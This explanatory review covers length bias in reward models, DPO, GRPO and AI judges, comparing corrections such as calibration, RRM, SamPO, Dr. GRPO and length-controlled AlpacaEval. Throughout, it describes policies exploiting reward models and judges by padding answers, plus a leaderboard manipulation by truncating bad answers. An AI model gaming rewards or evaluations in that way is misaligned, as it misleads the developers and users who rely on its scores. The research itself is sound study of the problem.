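Huang and colleagues applied the method to 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Calibration raised the benchmark score by 2.93 points on average, or by 3.11 when the researchers first subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character from the reward. Five models scored lower after calibration, by about one point at most. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The fixed penalty alone reduced it only to 0.21, partly because reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be negligible for one and severe for another.

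Part of the gain reflects the benchmark. The shorter response is the correct choice 60% of the time on RewardBench, and 90% of the time on its hardest chat questions. A correction that reduces reward models' preference for longer responses will therefore score well there even if some of that preference was justified. The researchers also tried multiplying the fitted curve by a constant before subtracting it. On average, reward models did best with a constant of 1.4, which subtracts more than the estimated effect of length.

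They also used eight reward models with a strong length bias to judge language models in place of GPT-4. They measured how much a language model's win rate changed when they told it to be detailed or concise. This measure (lower is better) ranged from 12% to 38% with the fixed length penalty and from 9% to 12% with calibration.

Training results don't depend on RewardBench's bias toward short answers. The researchers sampled five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, scored them, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. The table shows the average response length in characters and the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the trained model would beat a reference model if their responses were equally long.

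| Policy and reward model | Original scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% (2,404) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% (2,438) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% (2,365) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% (2,106) | 70.5% (1,780) |

In all four cases, responses became shorter and the win rate rose by seven to ten points. Calibration also reduced the drop that DPO had caused in the policies' scores on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These results are for reward models available in August 2024.

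Like ODIN, calibration works on responses to many prompts at once. In the earlier example of Australia's capital and vaccines, scores fell with length within each prompt but rose with length when the two prompts were combined. A straight line fitted to all six responses rises by about 0.0095 points per token. Subtracting that line from the scores would almost double the penalty of 0.01 points per token within each prompt, even though the reward model had no bias toward longer responses to correct.

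### When longer answers really are better

All three methods assume that whatever varies with length is not quality. In calibration, this is an explicit assumption that quality is independent of length. ODIN builds it into the loss by requiring a quality score that is uncorrelated with length. The product of experts applies it less strictly. The bias-only expert tends to learn patterns that correlate with length first, which leaves little training signal for the main expert to learn them.

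The assumption can hold even if some long answers are better than some short ones, as long as quality doesn't rise or fall with length on average. It may roughly hold when one model answers the same question several times and the longer versions mostly add padding. It fails when fuller answers are better, as with the question about a drug's side effects. It also fails when the stronger models in a collection write more, or when the prompts ask for brevity. Huang and colleagues mention this last case.

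When it fails, calibration can make a reward model penalise length, as balancing the training data can. Suppose a reward model scores content perfectly and ignores length, and that content and length have a correlation of 0.5. With both measured in standard deviations, the average score rises by 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length. Calibration subtracts this slope and leaves

content − 0.5 · length

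After the correction, if two responses are equally good but one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one scores half a point lower. With β at 0.1, optimal training would multiply the odds of the shorter response over the longer one by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The policy therefore learns to write shorter responses, even though the corrected score has no correlation with length.

Labels alone cannot always settle how much of the association is bias. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, prove this for the extreme case in which quality and a surface feature rise in exact proportion. If length is always k times quality, a score of

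a · quality + b · length

equals (a + bk) · quality. A reward model with no weight on length then fits the labels exactly as well as one with a great deal. In real data the two come apart in some pairs, and those pairs carry information about how much each matters. ODIN and calibration don't use that information to decide how much of the association is legitimate, because they require the final correlation to be zero in any case.

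Developers who know that longer answers should score somewhat higher on their prompts can choose to subtract only part of the calibration curve. Huang and colleagues found that response length fell fairly smoothly as they subtracted more of the curve. But the right fraction depends on how strongly quality and length are related, which is the unknown the correction was meant to deal with.

### Averaging several reward models

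Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, without specifying length or any other flaw in advance. The models make different errors, so a response that one overrates may not be overrated by the others. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested such ensembles at Google. The researchers pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on preferences. They could then build ensembles of five reward models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning, or in fine-tuning alone.

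The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt, so the median of five models' scores could be meaningless. The researchers therefore added a small penalty to the training loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

Ensembles did help. On Reddit summaries, those chosen by best-of-N sampling with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the supervised model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately.

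Summaries still doubled in length during reinforcement learning against an ensemble of reward models. In the preference data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. But every model in the ensemble had learned to score longer summaries higher, and did so even for summaries far longer than those typical of the training data.

Averaging could not have prevented this. If each score is the sum of quality, a length bonus shared by all the models, and an error specific to each model, averaging five models shrinks the independent errors but leaves the shared bonus unchanged. Anthropic's earlier check with two reward models had the same weakness, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that those two models also shared their pretraining, which would have made them agree even more.

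The shared error can also favour short responses. When the researchers trained policies to write factually consistent summaries, all the reward models in the ensemble favoured short summaries with fewer numbers, because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer places for errors. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that ensembles in earlier work slowed but did not prevent the exploitation of a reward model's flaws.

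### Responses borrowed from other prompts

*RRM*, short for robust reward model, extends the random pairing that Singhal and colleagues had tried. Liu and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, start with a prompt and its two responses and add the chosen and rejected responses from two other, randomly drawn prompts. These six responses give 14 new pairs for the original prompt:

- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other doesn't. The one that belongs is always labelled as better.
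- In six pairs, neither response belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

As with random pairing, features visible without reading the prompt, including length, bold text and stock opening phrases, become much less useful as predictors. Nobody has to list these features beforehand, which is an advantage over methods aimed at length alone.

Most of the new pairs were easy, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept only those where the model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. Adding these to the original 700,000 pairs gave 2.4 million training examples. The researchers then trained a reward model, starting from Gemma-2-9B, that reads both responses at once and predicts which is better.

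Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from the hardest chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Always choosing the shorter answer also works well on these questions. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers suggest that surface features affect mathematics and code less to begin with.

They also trained a version of ODIN on their own data. The table shows how policies trained with DPO on each reward model's preferences compare with GPT-4.

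| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM shortened responses by 29% and raised both win rates. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* also reports that this kind of data augmentation was effective. The ties made almost no difference in RRM, unlike in Moya and colleagues' hotel experiment, possibly because both responses in an RRM tie are off topic. A model can learn little from such pairs about how to choose between two relevant answers of different length.

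The mixed pairs have a similar limit. A reward model can get them right by checking whether a response fits the prompt, while still using length to choose between two responses that both fit. It can learn to do so from the original pairs, since the longer response won in about 60% of them. The filtering step may matter here because it keeps the pairs where relevance alone was not enough for the ordinary reward model. The researchers did not test the filter separately.

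At equal length, ODIN's policy had a much higher estimated win rate than the ordinary policy, but without the length adjustment its win rate was four percentage points lower. The judge may have favored the ordinary policy's answers because they were longer, or ODIN's shorter answers may have lacked something useful. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, ODIN's policy averaged 8.39, compared with 8.31 for RRM and 7.27 for the ordinary reward model. These scores make a large loss of content less likely.

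## Length growth that comes from the training objective, 2024 to 2025

The corrections of 2023 and 2024 mostly adjust a reward model or its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, and developers training models on mathematics often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer. Responses grew longer even in these two settings. Part of that growth may come from the training objective, the formula that turns labels or rewards into policy updates.

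### The implicit reward in DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the formula for the optimal policy, in which π is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt x add up to one. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the difference in reward. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

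−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)])

Developers can therefore train the policy on labelled pairs in one step, much as they would train a reward model. The term β · log(π/π₀) is the response's implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the starting model, and negative if less likely.

A language model's probability for a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

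β · Σₜ log[π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)/π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made every token in two responses about 2% more likely, a log ratio of 0.02 per token. The implicit reward is then 0.2 for a 100-token response and 0.6 for a 300-token response. Although the per-token change is the same, the DPO loss assigns a 60% probability to the longer response being preferred.

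The sum magnifies changes in either direction. If every token had become 2% less likely, the rewards would be −0.2 and −0.6, and the shorter response would have the higher reward. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so every response has an implicit reward of zero. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Those functions include ones that ignore length, so summing over tokens does not force DPO to favour long responses.

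Training on the labels also corrects a lead that comes from length alone. The DPO update raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, weighted by the predicted chance that the label is wrong. In the example, the weight is 0.40 if labellers chose the longer response and 0.60 if they chose the shorter one. If they chose each equally often, the updates would shrink the longer response's lead. But this correction works only for responses like those in the training pairs, and a policy can write much longer ones.

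### Answers twice as long as the training data

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. In the dialogues, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of DPO's β parameter produced longer answers.

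To counter this, the researchers subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward and derived DPO again. The new loss is

−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] + α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|))

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens. The plus sign looks wrong for a penalty, but the added term works like the bias-only expert in the product of experts: the policy learns less from pairs in which the chosen response is longer. With α at 0.01, the value the researchers used for dialogue, and β at 0.1, each extra token makes a response about 10% less likely than it would be under the optimal policy without the penalty.

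Policies trained with the length penalty wrote answers much closer in length to the supervised model's. GPT-4 judged the policies' answers to 256 prompts against the preferred responses in the data. At the same β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Park and colleagues also compared policies whose answers were about equally long. Those with a low β and a length penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than those with a high β and no penalty.

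Those gains come from comparing two ways of keeping answers short, a high β and a length penalty. The penalty targets length, while a high β also holds back useful changes, as in Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs.

Training on dialogue supports the same conclusion. Ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. After that, only length and distance from the starting model kept rising. The penalised policy improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and answers almost half as long. The researchers suspect that ordinary DPO first exploits GPT-4's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features.

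They also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the preference data, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the policy's own outputs. They concluded that the growth in length comes from responses unlike the training data, as it does when a policy exploits a separate reward model.

Some of the correlation between implicit reward and length would appear regardless of what the policy had learned. The average of log(π/π₀) over the tokens a policy might write next is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The implicit reward of a policy's own output therefore tends to increase as the output gets longer, even if training changed only its tone. The doubling of length was observed directly and doesn't depend on this correlation, but the correlation alone isn't enough to establish what caused the doubling.

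### Averaging over tokens and sampling them

The penalty leaves the sum over tokens in place. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum with an average and dropped the starting model from the loss. Their implicit reward is

(β/|y|) · Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

The chosen response's reward has to exceed the rejected response's by a fixed margin γ, which the loss subtracts from the difference between the two rewards. The researchers used the average because it is close to the quantity that guides the model when it generates text.

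Dividing by length is essential when the training objective leaves out the starting model. If a model's log-probability averages −0.5 per token, a 100-token response totals −50 and a 300-token response totals −150. When labellers prefer the longer one, training on totals has to close a gap of 100, which inflates the probability of long text. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the length-controlled win rate of one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text.

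DPO largely avoids this problem because the starting model also gives long responses low total log-probabilities, so the two cancel. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Yet DPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both methods' responses were 3% to 4% shorter than the starting model's. A stronger correlation therefore doesn't mean that a policy will write longer responses.

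*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced SamPO, which keeps DPO's sum but randomly samples only as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one contains. In the earlier example, SamPO would use 100 of the 300 tokens, and both responses would have an implicit reward of 0.2. Averaging would also make the rewards equal, but the researchers argue that it smooths away differences between tokens.

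Researchers tested DPO's dependence on length with two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In one set the chosen response was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set and averaged its accuracy over five standard tests.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6% | 49.7% |
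| All pairs | 52.0% | 52.8% |

The model scored 49.7% before preference training, so DPO on the pairs with shorter chosen responses made it much worse. Its accuracy on a test of following precise instructions fell from 37% to 6%. SamPO prevented most of this decline, which is good evidence that the number of tokens in the sum affects what DPO learns. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the chosen response in ordinary datasets isn't always the shorter one.

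Lu and colleagues argue that DPO makes models wordy because it overestimates the reward of longer chosen responses, which then contribute more to the updates. DPO's formula supports only part of this argument. A longer chosen response has more tokens whose probability the update raises, but overestimating its reward reduces the weight on the pair.

For their main comparison, they trained two models on all of UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the average answer length in tokens, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

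| Training | Tulu 2, 13B | Llama 3 Instruct, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262, 10.0% | 421, 22.9% |
| DPO | 372, 15.0% | 422, 23.2% |
| DPO with length penalty | 250, 13.4% | 377, 27.4% |
| SimPO | 336, 7.8% | 375, 31.3% |
| SamPO | 339, 17.6% | 375, 32.0% |

DPO added 110 tokens to Tulu's answers and SamPO added 77, so equalising the number of tokens removed 30% of the growth. The rest presumably came from the preference data, in which chosen responses tend to be longer, or from useful content. DPO added almost no length to Llama's answers, although the loss and the data were the same. The researchers suggest that Llama's earlier preference training had already settled the length of its answers.

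Results on the datasets that Park and colleagues used are less consistent. On Anthropic's dialogues, SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens and DPO's 250. On Reddit summaries, SamPO's were longer, at 70 tokens to DPO's 54. SimPO's dialogue answers were too short, averaging 15 tokens. When the preferred response in one dialogue offered to provide links, SimPO's policy replied only "Sure!". GPT-4 still chose SimPO's dialogue answers over the supervised model's 79% of the time, so a high win rate there doesn't show that an answer was adequate.

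SimPO's results seem to depend heavily on its settings. Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and found SimPO the best overall, while Lu and colleagues kept most settings the same across methods. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also attributes part of the wordiness to DPO's objective. The paper's modified loss cut output length by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

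### Repeated rounds of training

These experiments train on a fixed set of pairs. In each round of online preference training, the policy generates new responses, a judge or reward model labels them, and the policy trains on the new pairs. A slight preference for length can then accumulate across rounds.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, ran four such rounds on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They began with DPO on 10,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, then used 5,000 new prompts in each round. Iterative DPO took its labels from PairRM, a separate model trained to compare responses. SPA used no outside labeller in these rounds and labelled the response with the higher implicit reward as the better of the two.

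| Model | Average characters | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 901 | 7.6% |
| DPO on the first 10,000 pairs | 1,409 | 9.9% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 1,709 | 13.1% |
| SPA, four rounds | 2,412 | 14.2% |
| Preference Feature Preservation, four rounds | 1,187 | 15.2% |

SPA's answers grew by 71% over the four rounds without a separate reward model. The way the implicit reward is calculated probably explains this. The reward tends to rise with length on a policy's own outputs, and the policy wrote both responses in each pair. SPA would then have labelled the longer response as better more often than not, and each round would have trained the next policy on that preference. In these rounds, SPA used a β of 0.1 and Iterative DPO used 0.01. A lower β normally allows more growth, so the difference in β does not explain why SPA's answers were longer than Iterative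 DPO's.

Adding a length penalty to Iterative DPO's reward shortened its answers only from 1,709 characters to 1,689, while the length term from Park and colleagues shortened them to 1,613. In Preference Feature Preservation (PFP), a different approach, GPT-4o first infers which features, such as clarity, conciseness or depth, decided each original label. A classifier then assigns features to new prompts, and the researchers adjust the assignments so that every feature stays as common as it was in the original data. The policy then generates responses under a system prompt that describes the assigned features.

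Most of the effect on length seems to come from the system prompts, although Kim and colleagues credit the lack of growth to the preserved mix of features. DPO on the first 10,000 pairs already produced shorter answers with system prompts (1,135 characters) than without (1,409). After four rounds with randomly assigned features, answers averaged 1,211 characters, close to the full method's 1,187. Preserving the mix mattered more for the length-controlled win rate, which was 11.6% with random features.

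### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is correct. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives no bonus for length and doesn't depend on human labellers' preferences. Responses still get longer in this kind of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning without any supervised stage, wrote steadily longer responses as training went on, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason.

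Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO usually trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with it, which saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The policy instead writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each one's reward R with the group's average:

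Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R)/(standard deviation of R)

The result, called the advantage, applies to every token of response i. Leaving out the clipping that limits the size of each update, the policy maximises

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) · Σₜ ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ

where ρᵢₜ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The factor 1/|yᵢ| divides each response's update by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division introduces a length bias. Consider a group of two correct and two wrong answers:

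| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Update per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Correct | 300 | +1 | +0.0033 |
| Wrong | 100 | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong | 300 | −1 | −0.0033 |

The long wrong answer spreads its penalty over three times as many tokens, so training suppresses it less than the short wrong answer. Among correct answers, training reinforces the short one more. The policy therefore shifts towards short correct answers and long wrong ones, even though the checker gave both wrong answers the same score. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group doesn't contribute to this shift.

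Dividing by length has opposite effects in SimPO and GRPO because it applies to different quantities. SimPO divides the implicit reward, which would otherwise grow or shrink with the number of tokens. GRPO's reward is already independent of length, and dividing by length makes the reward's effect on the policy depend on length.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every text block has the same length. Their finding gives some support to the early view that longer outputs were an artefact of PPO, although Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness run is evidence against that view.

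Their fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the response's length. In the example, every token of a wrong answer then receives the same penalty, however long the answer is. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

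The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with the original GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, reward and response length rose together under both. With the original GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO largely stopped that growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was no less accurate. A Llama model with extra training on mathematics showed a similar difference in length.

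*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses another remedy, dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. Every token in a group then has equal weight, but tokens in a group of long responses each have less weight than those in a group of short ones. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still defines GRPO in its original form, which divides by the length of each response separately.

### Telling the causes apart

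With a learned reward, best-of-N sampling helps to separate the reward's contribution to length growth from the training objective's, as in AlpacaFarm, which compares it with PPO. DPO has no separate reward score to sample with, and its preference labels may also favour length. The cleanest test trains the same model twice on the same preference pairs and changes only how the loss counts tokens. SamPO's comparison with DPO comes close to this. By that measure, the objective caused 30% of the length growth for Tulu 2, but SamPO's correction made outputs longer on Reddit summaries, so no single figure for the objective's share can apply to DPO in general.

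With a checkable reward, the lengths of correct and wrong answers can help show whether growth comes from GRPO's division by response length or from useful reasoning. The division should lengthen mainly wrong answers, while useful reasoning should produce more correct answers, particularly on questions that need many steps. Lengths have to be compared within each question, because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

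Signs of reflection in the text are less reliable. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" in responses from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

A better test of whether length helps is to remove the suspected cause of the growth and see whether accuracy falls. Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by response length, shortened responses without reducing accuracy, so the extra tokens were not necessary for that accuracy. Responses still grew somewhat under Dr. GRPO as reward rose, and the division by length cannot explain that growth. It could reflect useful reasoning, but showing this would take another experiment, such as training the same model under a tighter token limit and comparing its accuracy on the same questions.

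## Length in AI judging and public rankings, 2023 to 2026

For mathematics and code, researchers can check whether longer responses are more accurate. For open-ended questions, they need a judge, usually another language model or a crowd of voters, to decide whether training improved the policy. If the judge also favours length, a policy that has learned to pad its answers wins more comparisons, and researchers don't notice the reward model's bias. Such a judge can also make a successful correction look like a failure. In the RRM experiments, ODIN's policy had a higher length-controlled win rate than the ordinary policy but a lower win rate without that control.

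Length bias is one part of a wider problem with AI judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* examined the many training methods whose claimed improvements in alignment are based on these judges' preferences, and found that those preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures.

### Do judges reward padding?

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI judges rate padded answers above the originals. GPT-4 rephrased the numbered list in each of 23 model answers without adding information, and the researchers inserted the new list before the original one. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer as better in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. All three correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical. With only 23 answers tested, GPT-4's two errors are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from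 about 1% to 28%.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) repeated the exercise on later models with two kinds of pairs. In expansion pairs, the longer answer contains added filler, while in truncation pairs, the shorter answer is incomplete, so the longer one should win. Scores on the expansion pairs are positive when a judge prefers the longer answer and zero when it has no preference. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. On the truncation pairs, every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

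A judge that always chose the longer answer would get every truncation pair right, so those pairs provide little evidence about Gemini or Llama. They are more informative about Claude and GPT-4o, because they rule out a simple preference for short answers. The same wordy policy could score higher with one judge and lower with another, so researchers can't assume the direction of the error without testing the judge they use.

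Human judges are not a neutral standard on length either. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) analysed the judgements that Zheng and colleagues released and found a strong correlation between answer length and win rate for both GPT-4 and the human experts. That correlation includes the effect of any useful content in the longer answers.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares the evaluated model's answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because human annotators showed similar biases on its data. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for longer answers much as a policy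 exploits a reward model.

The remedy in Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, is to estimate the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers m) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh((ℓ_m − ℓ_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

Here m is the evaluated model and b the baseline. The θ terms measure their general strength. The length term contains the lengths ℓ of the two answers, the standard deviation s of the difference in length, and a coefficient φ fitted separately for each model. Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a very large gap in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline, where γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x and the ψ terms set how strongly it affects each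 model.

The second step sets the length term to zero and averages what remains over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 · average of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

Suppose that θ_m − θ_b is −0.4, φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.4), or 40%. Doubling the length gap would raise the uncorrected chance from 59% to only 64%.

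On the real leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus wrote answers about a third shorter than the baseline's, and the correction raised its win rate from 29.0% to 40.4%. Open models trained on preferences tended to do worse after the correction. One of these models, whose developers had combined DPO with best-of-16 sampling, wrote answers more than a quarter longer than the baseline's and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The researchers consider this consistent with open models exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias.

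To test how easily a developer could manipulate the score, they asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives the win rates under each instruction, before and after correcting for length.

| Model | Concise, original | Detailed, original | Concise, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
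| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The typical variation in a model's score across these two instructions and the standard prompt fell from 25% to 10% of the model's average. The improvement was uneven. After the correction, Mixtral's score hardly changed between the concise and detailed instructions, while the older GPT-4 still gained 12 points, compared with 14 before. Some of that remaining gain may be deserved, since a model trying to be as brief as possible may leave out things a reader needs.

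The correction also brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The Arena's rankings weren't adjusted for length at the time, and its voters also favoured longer answers. The closer match therefore suggests that the AI judge favoured length more than the voters did, and that the correction removed this excess. It doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias, because a score with no length bias might match the Arena less well.

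Developers can game any such regression. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaves its good ones alone, the regression attributes the bad answers' losses to their length. Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs, which then had a win rate of 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. A mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient, φ, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2% and hardly affected entries that had not been manipulated.

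### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* said nobody would expect it to rank near the top three on peak ability, and described its distinctive style of lists and line breaks. LMSYS, which ran the Arena, responded that August with a correction for style.

The Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features of the answers to that regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature enters as a relative difference,

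(feature of A − feature of B)/(feature of A + feature of B)

which LMSYS then normalises. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens the length difference is about 0.02, and for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. A model's corrected score is its strength after the regression has assigned part of the votes to these features.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
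|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, a length coefficient of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes against an otherwise equal answer, a slight advantage. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

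The next table shows how the ranks of some models changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, but for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini, controlling for formatting alone changed the rank more than controlling for length alone. A coefficient measures the effect of a standard difference in a feature, while a model's rank also depends on how much its answers differ from its rivals' in that feature. Small changes in score can also cause large changes in rank, since five models shared sixth place before the correction.

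Style control later spread. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival ranking based on human votes, includes a section on it. In August 2025 Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry because style has different effects there (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026), which implies that other leaderboards were already correcting for style. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two more biases in a new kind of vote: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

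### The experimental Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". After users asked questions, the Arena published the results of more than 2,000 of that version's battles. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Arena also promised to add the downloadable version and changed its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental.

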